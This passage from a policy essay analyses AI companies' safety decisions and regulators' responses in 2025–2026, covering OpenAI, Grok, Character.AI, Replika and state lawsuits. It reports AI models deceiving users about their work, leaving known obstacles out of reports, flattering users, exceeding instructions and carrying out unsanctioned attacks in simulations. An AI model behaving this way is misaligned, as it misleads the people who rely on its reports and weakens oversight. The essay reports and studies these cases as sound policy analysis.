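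Holding the model back was awkward for OpenAI. The news came out on 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gave the company credit for holding the model back but thought it negligent to leave such decisions to any private firm, because its rivals had every reason to take advantage of the delay.

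Several things made the decision easier, though. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions. Its executives were about to meet President Trump, and investors were already reacting badly to news about unsafe models. Launching a deceptive model that week could have been a political disaster. Customers also dislike these faults, whereas many people enjoy flattery. A business that asks an AI agent to fix its software wants an honest account of what the agent did.

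The delay was also short. OpenAI kept the base model for later versions and released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about two to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 would have come out. Its *Deployment safety* page also lists a safety report on another model in the series, GPT-6.1 Terra.

The replacement, GPT-6.2, was not clearly better than the model already on sale. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception". Leaving out known obstacles is uncomfortably close to one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. The published comparison is with GPT-6, so GPT-6.2 may still have been far more honest than GPT-6.1. To judge whether OpenAI kept to its standard,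 outsiders would need all three models' scores on the same tests and the score at which OpenAI refuses to launch.

OpenAI treated GPT-6 Astra, which it was already selling, differently. On the day OpenAI confirmed the GPT-6.1 decision, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI kept selling it. Withdrawing a product that people pay for costs much more than delaying one they have never used, which may also be why OpenAI's 2025 rollback only returned users to an earlier version of GPT-4o that was also flattering.

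Neither product that OpenAI held back clearly shows safety staff overcoming a large commercial interest on their own. Adult mode was expected to earn little, and holding back GPT-6.1 Astra set the company back a few weeks. When users liked the product and few outsiders were watching, as in April 2025 and at Meta in early 2024, the safety staff lost at least part of the argument. Five cases can't establish a rule, but these fit the incentive formula, in which a company is more likely to wait when delay costs little and it expects to pay for the harm.

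### Reorganisations, resignations and broken commitments

Safety staff also have to keep their jobs long enough to use what they learn. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI closed its preparedness team in July 2026, which the company denies. If the report is right, this was the third safety group OpenAI had dissolved, after one on superalignment (the control of AI much more capable than people) and one on readiness for human-level AI. OpenAI said in The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times and OpenAI agree that senior people in existing teams now handle these risks, but disagree about whether that amounts to disbanding the team.

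One can reasonably argue for spreading the safety work out. Warnings sent to a central team can pile up unread, while an expert who sits with the engineers sees problems earlier. The leaders report to the head of safety, so they may also depend less on product managers than ordinary members of a product team do. But with the old team, outsiders knew whom to blame if it missed something. In August, after the reported change, OpenAI slowed its next model over cyber risks, so the new arrangement did not stop the company from acting on a safety concern.

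Johannes Heidecke's departure in July 2026 may matter more to ordinary users than what happened to the preparedness team, because as head of safety systems he had led the work on making ChatGPT safer for vulnerable people. He left as OpenAI moved safety back into its research division. Chloé Bakalar, the ethics lead, and Josh Achiam, the chief futurist, have also left. But Business Insider counted twelve executives who had left OpenAI by August 2026, including senior commercial staff, so some of the safety departures may be ordinary turnover at a chaotic company. Working out how many would require comparing how often safety staff and other staff leave.

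David Robinson's resignation is harder to attribute to ordinary turnover, because he gave a reason. Robinson had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, and Digital Market Reports wrote in October 2026 that he had quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to. The GPT-6.1 decision, only days old, supports the claim about slowing down. But it doesn't refute Robinson's criticism, because a company can hold back one model and still make life difficult for people who raise concerns.

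A company can drop a safety commitment as easily as it can disband a team. Anthropic had promised not to train or release more capable models if its safeguards could not keep up, even if that meant pausing alone. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause alone. Its main reason was that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the less careful ones set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. This is a serious argument, and a company that no longer believes in a promise should probably say so before the promise is tested. But a promise to pause is useful mainly when pausing is expensive, and competition makes it expensive. If competition is also a good enough reason to drop the promise, then the promise gave people little protection in the situations where they most needed it.

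Anthropic's promise concerned catastrophic risks, but the same reasoning could apply to a companion app. A firm that had promised to delay a feature until it had studied emotional dependence could cite a rival that had made no such promise as a reason to release the feature early.

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, published on 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to leave. The five cases offer some support for this view. Meta went ahead despite its safety leaders' objections, and an employee who is repeatedly overruled may mostly be helping the company's reputation. People who leave can also speak more freely. Gretchen Krueger, who had tested how OpenAI's technology handled suicidal thoughts years before the lawsuits, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries after leaving that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it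 was foreseen".

The case for staying on a safety team is that someone will do the job anyway. If the testers who disliked the April 2025 update had resigned a month earlier, OpenAI might have replaced them with people who noticed nothing. OpenAI's researchers voiced the concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra, and staff objections were part of the reason adult mode was dropped. Employees who stay also write the messages and memos that later reach reporters and courts.

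Whether a safety employee should stay or leave probably depends on the job. Someone who can delay a launch, or whose objections reach the board, gives up much more influence by leaving than someone whose warnings go only to the manager in charge of the launch. Moving to a regulator or an outside testing group would let that person keep using their expertise, but they would no longer see the next product before its release.

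### The cases nobody hears about

The public is likely to hear about a safety team's defeats more often than its successes. Suppose a safety team tells a product manager that a new companion character encourages teenagers to keep secrets from their parents, and the manager deletes the character that afternoon. Nobody outside the company will know. If the manager refuses and a child is harmed, there might be a lawsuit and a newspaper investigation.

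This can distort the picture a great deal. Let v be the share of disputes that safety staff win, a the chance that the public hears about a win, and b the chance that it hears about a loss. The share of wins among the disputes that become public is then

v × a / (v × a + (1 − v) × b)

Suppose safety staff won 80 of 100 disputes, and the public learned of 5% of the wins and 40% of the losses. The public would then know of four wins and eight losses, so the staff would seem to lose two-thirds of the time.

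But the bias can also make safety teams look stronger than they are, because companies like to publicise their restraint. Suppose the safety staff win only 20 of the 100 disputes, the company announces half of those wins, and only 5% of the 80 losses become public. The public then hears about ten wins and four losses. Losses can stay hidden when the harm is slow. A person who becomes dependent on a chatbot over two years will probably never learn that someone objected to one of its features. Confidentiality agreements also hide losses, and in June 2024 current and former OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking AI companies to release their workers from such agreements.

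Since nobody knows a or b, two products held back out of five is compatible with almost any true rate of success. The problem is worse because the cases became public through leaks and lawsuits, so they are far from a random sample. Anonymous employees described the rushed tests of 2024. Meta's messages came out in a state lawsuit. The public learned of the OpenAI safety committee's two requests for delay only because the committee's chair testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit. The Wall Street Journal first reported the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, although OpenAI confirmed and explained it the same day.

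Even a complete list of objections would miss some of a safety team's successes and failures. A product manager may drop an idea because she knows the team would object, which is a success for the team. The list would also miss the team's failure if a tester said nothing because OpenAI ignored his colleagues last time.

### Records that would answer the question

The most useful record would be a log of every formal safety objection to a launch, kept at the time and not reconstructed after something has gone wrong. For each objection, the company would write down:

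- the product or change, and the harm the objector expected
- who objected, and whether they could block the launch or only advise against it
- the evidence, including any failed test and whether anyone later changed or reran it
- the planned launch date, and what the company expected a delay to cost
- who decided, what they decided and why
- what had happened to users six months and two years later

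A safety team's overall success rate can be misleading unless it is broken down by the expected cost of delay. Suppose a team wins 45 of 50 disputes in which a delay would cost under $1 million, but only 2 of 10 in which it would cost over $50 million. Its success rate is 78% overall but 20% in the expensive disputes.

Whether the products later cause harm matters because safety staff can be wrong. If a company overrules 20 objections and 19 of the products prove harmless, its managers may have good judgement, depending on how much harm the twentieth did. Winning every dispute isn't necessarily a good sign either, because a team may object only when it already knows that management agrees.

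Other records would help with cases that never become formal disputes. A company could record when it scheduled each launch and when it began each safety test, which would show whether it often schedules launches before testing begins. It could check whether people who object to launches leave or lose their jobs within a year more often than their colleagues do. It could also survey staff anonymously about whether they had kept a concern to themselves, and why. Researchers have been able to study risk officers at banks partly because banks disclose more about who holds these jobs and how much power they have.

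Lawyers can use a company's log of safety objections against it. New Mexico put frank messages from Meta's safety staff in a court filing. A cautious company lawyer might therefore tell employees to raise concerns by phone. Companies could also improve their record by filling the log with trivial objections and accepting them. Someone outside the company would have to check a sample of entries against emails and test results, and staff would need a way to report objections missing from the log.

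Dated messages in the Model Behavior team's Slack channel would show whether its testers had identified the flattery before OpenAI launched the April 2025 update. OpenAI presumably has these messages and could use them to settle at least this dispute.

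## How fast regulators act and what changes when they do

Regulators rarely see a consumer AI product before the public does. They usually learn of a problem from the news, a complaint or a private lawsuit, and then write to the company. In five well-known cases, the company usually changed something within days or weeks of the first official contact, while the regulator's final decision took about two years or still has not come. It is much harder to tell whether the regulator caused the change.

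### Grok's sexualised images

On 31 December 2025 Elon Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Users of X, his social network, began asking Grok's account there to undress women and children in real photographs. Grok published at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, according to estimates in The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*. X first responded by warning that it would punish anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content (Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026)). That put the blame on users, although X could have switched the feature off at any time.

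The UK regulator Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting people in the UK. X restricted the feature on 8 January. If it had done so on 5 January, Grok would have made roughly 600,000 fewer images, assuming a steady rate. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. By 15 January X said it had stopped the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. Ofcom (2026) welcomed the change but kept the investigation open.

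After the fix, Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people, even when the user told it that those people had not consented.

Ofcom could investigate X but not the making of illegal images on Grok's standalone service. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that when a chatbot makes an image without searching the internet, British law generally covers the image only if it is pornographic or users can share it with one another on the service. Ofcom could therefore do little about a private chatbot that made a picture of a man's colleague in a bikini, even if he then emailed it to the office.

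Grok's owner, now called SpaceXAI, made changes to the standalone service anyway. In an October update, Ofcom reported that at the time of the scandal the company had blocked images of real people in revealing clothes. It had since stopped people with UK internet addresses from making or viewing pornography with Grok's image tools, and had barred companion characters such as "Ani" from sexually explicit conversations with UK users. Ofcom had also found that X accounts without proof of age could sometimes see pornography. X fixed this, and Ofcom dropped that part of its investigation.

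The rest of the investigation continues. By early December, eleven months after the first contact, Ofcom seems not to have issued even a provisional decision.

The European Commission has been no quicker. It asked X about Grok in September 2025, after the chatbot posted antisemitic content, according to Sigmalive's *Έρευνα στα συστήματα συστάσεων Grok και X βάσει του DSA*. In early January 2026 it ordered X to keep all its documents about Grok until the end of the year, and on 26 January it opened a formal case under the Digital Services Act. The Commission is examining whether X assessed Grok's risks before adding it to the network, and can impose interim measures if X fails to make meaningful changes (The Brussels Times' *EU opens fresh probe into X over sexually explicit images*).

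On 3 December the case still had no outcome. The EU's new ban on nudification apps had begun to apply the day before, so legislators had passed a law and put it into effect while the Commission was still working on a case under the old one. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, asked whether Europe needs more AI rules or should enforce the ones it has. An earlier case against X gives some idea of the usual pace. The Commission opened it in December 2023, fined X €120 million two years later for faults such as deceptive design, and in July 2026 approved X's plan to comply, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). At that speed, a fine over Grok would come in early 2028.

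Three Asian governments blocked Grok before investigating it. Indonesia acted on 10 January, Malaysia the next day, and the Philippines followed within a week. All three had restored access by early February, after the company promised safeguards. The blocks gave the company a reason to negotiate, but X was already changing Grok worldwide, so it is hard to say what the blocks added.

Politicians also pressed Ofcom both to act quickly and to hold back. The UK's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that victims would not accept any delay, while a US State Department official, Sarah Rogers, accused Britain of considering "a Russia-style X ban" (City AM's *Ofcom investigation launched into Grok AI deepfakes on X*).

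### Character.AI's restrictions and bankruptcy

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had killed himself that February. Her suit alleged that the company's chatbots had drawn him into an emotionally and sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. The same week, before any regulator had announced an investigation, the company announced new safety features, including a pop-up that directed users to a crisis line.

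Texas announced an investigation of Character.AI in December 2024. Illinois and several other states also began investigating after Garcia's suit and found possible violations of consumer and privacy law, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). In October 2025 Character.AI said it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. This was a big step for a company with so many young users, but it didn't take full effect until late November, 13 months after Garcia sued. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators when it explained the decision.

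In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had hired the company's founders, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. They did not publish the terms, so outsiders don't know whether the settlements require any changes to the product.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. Its troubles included lawsuits, rising operating costs and the loss of its core team to Google, according to The News' *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to $20M disney asset sale*.

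Character.AI's bankruptcy showed how fragile voluntary protections can be. On 14 October, 40 attorneys general told the court that the limits on minors were incomplete, that nothing compelled the company to keep them, and that a buyer could reverse them. On 20 November the states formally objected to the sale. By then the coalition had 42 members, according to California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). The company planned to sell the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. In some chats, users had described self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts. The states complained that the contract did not require the buyer to honour existing privacy policies or deletion requests (Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026)).

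The leading bidder for the app was Smirks and Pangs, a company formed the day before Character.AI chose it to open the bidding. Its owners were secret at first, and a federal bankruptcy watchdog and a court-appointed privacy examiner objected. They withdrew the objection only after learning that a fund called Octave was funding the bid, according to Exame's *Character.AI tem leilão marcado e oferta inclui chats* (2026).

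Smirks and Pangs won the auction for Character.AI's app and business. Character.AI announced on 2 December that the price was $24.7 million in cash, or about $32 million including other benefits, and that it would also sell Disney a technology licence for $20 million. The sale excludes the accounts and data of under-18s. Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand* interpreted this exclusion as an answer to the states' concerns.

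Leaving minors' accounts out of the sale solves only part of the problem. The 2.1 million figure counts people who gave an age under 18 when they registered, so the chats of a 14-year-old who claimed to be 21 may still be sold. The exclusion also doesn't require the new owner to keep minors off the app.

The sale still needs a judge's approval, and a hearing is due to begin on 7 December. The attorneys general and the privacy examiner have asked for a week's delay (Geoghegan, 2026, *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*). Any state that later wins penalties against the old company will have to compete with its other creditors.

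### Italy's emergency orders

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, can restrict a company's use of personal data before it finishes an investigation. In early 2023 it imposed such restrictions on the companies behind two chatbots within two months.

On 2 February 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered Luka, the maker of Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. The Garante was worried about children and emotionally vulnerable people, and Replika did not check users' ages. That month Luka removed erotic role-play for users around the world. The final decision did not come until April 2025, when the Garante fined Luka €5 million and found that the age checks Luka had since introduced were still deficient.

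On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT exposed some users' chat titles and payment details. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, saying the company had no legal basis for collecting so much of it and did not check users' ages. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy the next day.

In April the Garante set out what OpenAI had to do before ChatGPT could return to Italy. The company published clearer privacy information, let people object to the use of their data in training, and asked Italian users to confirm that they were over 18, or over 13 with a parent's consent. ChatGPT came back on 28 April. The process took four weeks, much less time than Ofcom has spent on Grok.

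The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024 and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, saying it was nearly 20 times the company's Italian revenue in the relevant period, and appealed. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and reportedly annulled it a year later.

Both emergency orders rested on privacy law, which gave the Garante power over chatbots years before any law on chatbots existed. Privacy law also limited what the Garante could ask for. A child can get past an age check by ticking a box to say he is over 13, and none of the conditions for ChatGPT's return covered what the chatbot might say to a suicidal teenager.

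### The states against OpenAI

The attorneys general warned OpenAI more than a year before most of them sued. On 25 August 2025, 44 of them wrote to a dozen AI companies, including OpenAI, about chatbots having sexual conversations with children, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025). Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI the next day. OpenAI introduced parental controls at the end of September.

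A second letter followed in December. In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and New York's attorney general subpoenaed the company on behalf of 42 states. The subpoena covered records on how ChatGPT keeps users engaged, how it treats minors and older people, and its tendency to flatter (eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August.

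On 14 October Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. The states used the same lawyers, and long passages of their complaints are identical (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming without good grounds that its products were safe. They point to guardrails that users can easily get around, a broken pledge of computing power for safety research, and the app's rating as suitable for children of 12 or 13. They also accuse OpenAI of using flattery and imitations of human feeling to make people dependent, and of collecting children's data without proper consent.

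The states want several things from the courts:

- Changes to ChatGPT. The orders would cover how it works, particularly with young users, and make OpenAI disclose its risks clearly.
- Money. The states seek civil penalties, damages and the profits OpenAI made from young users who came to harm, according to Geo.tv's *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026).
- Deletion of data. Some complaints ask OpenAI to erase personal information that it allegedly collected unlawfully from minors (Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*).
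- Limits on research. The states want to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models share human values, according to Report.az's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026). Arkansas also wants a halt to tests of advanced models until OpenAI has adequate safeguards (Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children*).

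The last demand goes well beyond consumer protection. A state judge can fairly easily decide whether an advertisement misled parents, but would struggle to decide whether a self-improving model is aligned with human values.

OpenAI replied that it has protections for young people that many other AI products lack, including parental controls and reminders to take a break, and that no system can be perfect. According to company figures reported in *States Sue OpenAI, Claiming ChatGPT Gives Young Users Dangerous Advice* (McLaughlin, 2026), 90% of teenage users use ChatGPT only for learning, building skills or getting things done, and half of those who use it for conversation take a break when reminded.

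These figures are reassuring about most teenagers, but the lawsuits are largely about the others. If half of the teenagers who talk to ChatGPT take the suggested break, the other half keep talking to it. The new protections also don't answer the main charge, which is about whether what OpenAI told parents was true before it added parental controls in September 2025. These protections may matter more when a judge considers what OpenAI still needs to change.

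Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, quoted Sam Altman as saying that the world should accept some bad things in return for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. "We refuse to accept that," she said in HPPR's *Kansas attorney general and others move to sue OpenAI in state courts* (2026). Altman has a point, since a chatbot with more than a billion users will probably harm some of them however careful its maker is. But a company that asks the public to accept a risk should describe it honestly, and the states accuse OpenAI of failing to do that.

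The states sued separately instead of waiting for Congress or suing together. Kris Kobach of Kansas pointed out that Congress had more than 150 AI bills and most had not had a committee vote. Bird said that suing separately let each state use its own consumer law, and Nebraska's attorney general wanted a Nebraska jury to decide what harm Nebraska had suffered. The drawback is that, counting Florida's suit, nine state courts are hearing much the same claims and could order OpenAI to do different things.

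More states have sued since. Texas brought a case under its deceptive-practices law in late October, according to The Post Newspaper's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026). On 17 November Oregon asked for at least $2.035 billion, based on how many children in the state use ChatGPT or have access to it. Oregon relies partly on Common Sense Media's tests of ChatGPT for Teens, in which the chatbot gave no hotline, professional or other medical resource in response to a quarter of more than 200 prompts that called for a crisis response (Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit* (2026)). If those results are right, the version OpenAI launched after the subpoena still had a serious fault.

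No court has yet ruled on the states' claims against OpenAI. In October 2023, dozens of states sued Meta over teenagers' use of social media, and they settled nearly three years later, in August 2026. The OpenAI cases could easily last until 2029.

### How long each case took

These are the main dates, with the Grok investigations in the UK and the EU shown separately:

| Case | First known harm | First official contact | First product change | Final decision | Time from contact to decision |
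|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, UK | 31 December 2025 | 5 January 2026 | 8 January 2026 | None yet | 11 months so far |
| Grok, EU | 31 December 2025 | Early January 2026 about these images | 8 January 2026 | None yet | 11 months so far |
| Character.AI, US states | February 2024 | December 2024, when Texas announced its investigation | October 2024 | None known | About 2 years so far |
| Replika, Italy | By early 2023 | 2 February 2023 | February 2023 | €5 million fine, April 2025 | 26 months |
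| ChatGPT, Italy | 20 March 2023 | 30 March 2023 | 31 March 2023, when OpenAI withdrew it | €15 million fine, December 2024, which a court later suspended | 21 months |
| ChatGPT, US states | April 2025 | 25 August 2025 | September 2025 | None yet | 15 months so far |

The dates of first harm are the least certain. Character.AI's chatbots may have hurt other children before February 2024, and the public did not hear about Garcia's son or Adam Raine until their parents sued. A regulator could not have acted on either death before learning of it. Grok's images were public from the start, which is probably the main reason Ofcom could respond within a week.

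The first product change can also mislead, because it may be small. Character.AI added a crisis pop-up within days of Garcia's suit but took another year to stop minors from having open-ended chats.

### Threats, orders and fines

Companies made most of the changes in these cases under threat. No regulator had ordered X to restrict Grok on 8 January, Character.AI to turn minors away or OpenAI to add parental controls. Companies can make such changes quickly because they don't have to wait for anyone to prove a breach. But they also choose the fix themselves, so it may be weak. X first limited some of Grok's image features to paying subscribers, and the Commission's spokesperson replied that abuse material was just as unacceptable in a paid service. A company can also reverse a voluntary change, as the attorneys general warned in the Character.AI bankruptcy.

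Legal orders produced fewer changes. The Garante's orders took ChatGPT offline and set conditions for its return, and the Asian governments blocked access to Grok. In these five cases, no US court has yet ordered a change to a chatbot, and neither Ofcom nor the Commission has ordered a change to Grok.

Fines have mattered least so far. OpenAI's Italian fine ran into trouble in court, and it is unclear whether Luka has paid its €5 million fine. None of the other cases has produced a penalty. The prospect of a fine can still influence a company. Ofcom, for example, could fine X enough to give it good reason to answer letters on time.

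Ofcom has fined smaller companies more quickly. By January 2026, less than a year after its new powers took effect, it had investigated more than 90 platforms and issued six fines, including one to an AI nudification site that lacked robust age checks. In September Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for ignoring a request for information, and announced at the same time that the site now had age checks. Ofcom can easily tell whether a site has any age checks, but it is much harder to judge whether X properly assessed the risks of a chatbot that can draw anything, which probably explains part of the delay over Grok.

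### Why a fair process takes months

Ofcom has responded to complaints about delay by saying that investigations typically take months, and that a fair process makes decisions robust enough to "stick". X must have a chance to see the evidence and reply. If Ofcom had fined X in January without giving it that chance, X could have appealed on that ground alone and might have escaped a penalty it deserved. The process also protects companies that have done nothing wrong.

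This is a good argument against imposing a large fine in a week, but a much weaker one for leaving a dangerous feature switched on during an investigation. A regulator can order a temporary stop, hear the company's side and lift the order if it was a mistake. The Garante did roughly this in 2023, and its order led to changes in ChatGPT within a month. A long process also doesn't guarantee that a decision will last, since the fine the Garante imposed after nearly two years of work ran into trouble in court.

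Temporary orders can themselves do harm. Everyone in Italy lost access to ChatGPT for four weeks, including students and programmers who had never had a problem with it. Ofcom would have to ask a court to block X in the UK, and it says the legal threshold is high because a block would restrict free expression. In the Grok case, a narrower order would have done much less harm. X could have switched off the editing of real people's photographs for a week while the rest of the network kept running.

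How much speed matters also depends on the kind of harm. When Grok was making 200,000 images a day, even three days mattered. Emotional dependence on a companion app may develop over a year, so an investigation of several months could still protect many users if it starts when the first signs appear.

### Telling enforcement from publicity

Regulators can easily get too much credit for these changes. Ofcom first wrote to X during a worldwide scandal, and X might have restricted Grok that week anyway. The attorneys general wrote to OpenAI one day before the Raines sued, so the dates alone can't show whether the letter or the lawsuit led to parental controls. Lawsuits, regulatory action and publicity also reinforce one another. Garcia's private suit prompted the states' investigations of Character.AI, the states' complaints against OpenAI cite suits by bereaved parents, and regulators' letters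 attract press coverage.

Where a company changes its product is some of the best evidence of whether a regulator caused the change. After talks with Ofcom, SpaceXAI restricted pornography for people with UK internet addresses. News about Grok had spread worldwide, so if publicity had been the main cause, the company would have had little reason to limit the restriction to the UK. OpenAI likewise withdrew ChatGPT only from Italy. Luka removed Replika's erotic role-play everywhere, so it is much less clear that the Italian order was the reason.

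Another sign that enforcement is working is when a company fixes a problem that only the regulator had noticed. Ofcom found a gap in X's age checks while examining evidence from its investigation, and X closed the gap after Ofcom raised it. Newspapers and private lawyers seem to have had little to do with the fix. This change was smaller than the January restrictions, but there is better evidence that Ofcom caused it.

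Researchers could measure the effect more precisely by testing a product in two countries. Suppose they send an image generator 100 requests to undress a photograph from the UK and 100 from Canada, before and after a British order. In the UK the number that succeed falls from 80 to 10, and in Canada from 80 to 50. The estimated effect of the order is

(80 − 10) − (80 − 50) = 40

The order would then account for 40 of the 70 requests that no longer work in the UK, and publicity, lawsuits and the company's own efforts for the other 30. The method assumes that those other pressures were equally strong in both countries. It also understates the regulator's effect if the company extends part of the British fix to Canada, as companies often do because one version is cheaper to run than two. The researchers should repeat the test six months later, after news coverage has faded, because a fix that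 has disappeared by then was probably a response to the coverage.

Internal documents could show, in some cases, whether enforcement or publicity led a company to change its product. A message telling engineers to finish a filter before Ofcom's deadline would be strong evidence for enforcement, while one about advertisers leaving would suggest that publicity mattered more. The lawsuits against OpenAI may make such messages public, as New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta did.

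The sale of Character.AI may soon test the company's restriction on minors. The old company turned minors away while it faced state investigations, private lawsuits and bad press. If the judge approves the sale without a condition about minors and the new owner lets them back in, the restriction will have lasted only as long as the pressure on the old company.

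## Who has the information and expertise to judge a product

The company that runs a chatbot holds most of the evidence about whether it harms people, including the conversations and the results of safety tests and A/B tests. Outsiders have the product, whatever the company publishes, and whatever users or their families are willing to share.

Families may know very little about how a relative uses a chatbot. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American health policy analyst, killed herself in February 2025 after confiding for months in a ChatGPT "therapist" called Harry, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). Her parents and best friend did not know how bad things were, and her human therapist did not know she was suicidal. Her parents learned about Harry months later, when the friend looked through Rottenberg's laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation.

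### How OpenAI counted users in distress

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many users show signs of serious distress in a given week. The percentages below come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), and the numbers of people assume the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time:

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | People | Share of messages |
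|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05%, including implicit signs |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people show more than one of these signs, so the total could be anywhere from 1.2 million to about 3 million.

OpenAI first wrote detailed guides to what a worrying conversation looks like, and outside clinicians reviewed its definitions. It then looked for such conversations in real use. It warned that these conversations are so rare that small differences in method can change the results a lot.

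Some arithmetic shows how much. Let f be the share of users the system flags, r the share of true cases it catches, and e the share of all other users it flags by mistake. The true share of users in distress, p, is then

p = (f − e) / (r − e)

Suppose a system flags 0.22% of users and catches 80% of the true cases. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, true cases make up 0.15% of users, or 1.2 million people. If it wrongly flags 0.05%, they make up 0.21%, or 1.7 million, and if it wrongly flags 0.2%, only 0.025%, or about 200,000. OpenAI acknowledged that it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases, but did not give the error rates in its announcement.

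Only OpenAI could have produced these estimates, because no one else can search the conversations. A survey of 10,000 users would reach only about 15 people who had shown signs of suicidal planning that week, and some of them would not admit it to a stranger.

Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* pointed out that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024, so many users were probably in distress before they opened ChatGPT. To find out whether ChatGPT made them worse, OpenAI could run an A/B test comparing how often users of two versions show signs of distress. Outsiders can't run that test without OpenAI's help.

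Three former federal consumer-protection officials, writing for Georgetown Law (2025), complained that OpenAI had not described its method in detail or explained why it left out problems such as substance abuse, and they asked for regular updates. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* gave a new total of 900 million weekly users but no new estimates of distress. In August, NPR was still using the previous October's estimate of 0.15% of weekly users, which at the new total came to 1.35 million people.

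OpenAI has published newer results on how its models behave in long simulated conversations about self-harm. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, the models followed OpenAI's safety policies in about 99% of responses, compared with 86% for an earlier model. These results are encouraging about the chatbot's behavior, but they don't show how many users are in trouble.

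Still, the Cyberbullying Research Center credited OpenAI with being one of the only major companies to publish such numbers, and suspected that other chatbots have similar patterns of use. Publishing an estimate exposes a company to criticism that its rivals can avoid by not counting. If publishing remains voluntary, other companies have little reason to start.

### What X left out

Self-reporting can fail even when the law requires it. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, X has to assess the risks its service creates and report on them every year. Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports so far mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk, although X had built the chatbot into its network.

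X did discuss child sexual abuse material, which it called a "highly adversarial area", but it concluded that its controls were managing the problem and rated the spread of such material a "low risk item". Grok then produced at least 23,000 such images during the scandal that began in late December 2025. X's sections on protecting minors dealt mostly with checking users' ages and controlling minors' access to the network, which don't help a child whose photograph somebody else uploads.

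Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. The European Commission hasn't ruled on that. If she is right, the Commission received three reports that omitted the most dangerous feature. An omission like that is much harder for an official to notice than a doubtful number.

### What regulators can demand

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children who use their chatbots as companions. They were Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC used its power under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without a specific law-enforcement purpose. Its questions covered how the companies:

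- make money from users' engagement
- develop and approve characters
- test for harm before and after launch, and reduce it
- tell users and parents about the risks
- enforce their own rules, including age limits
- use or share what people say in conversations

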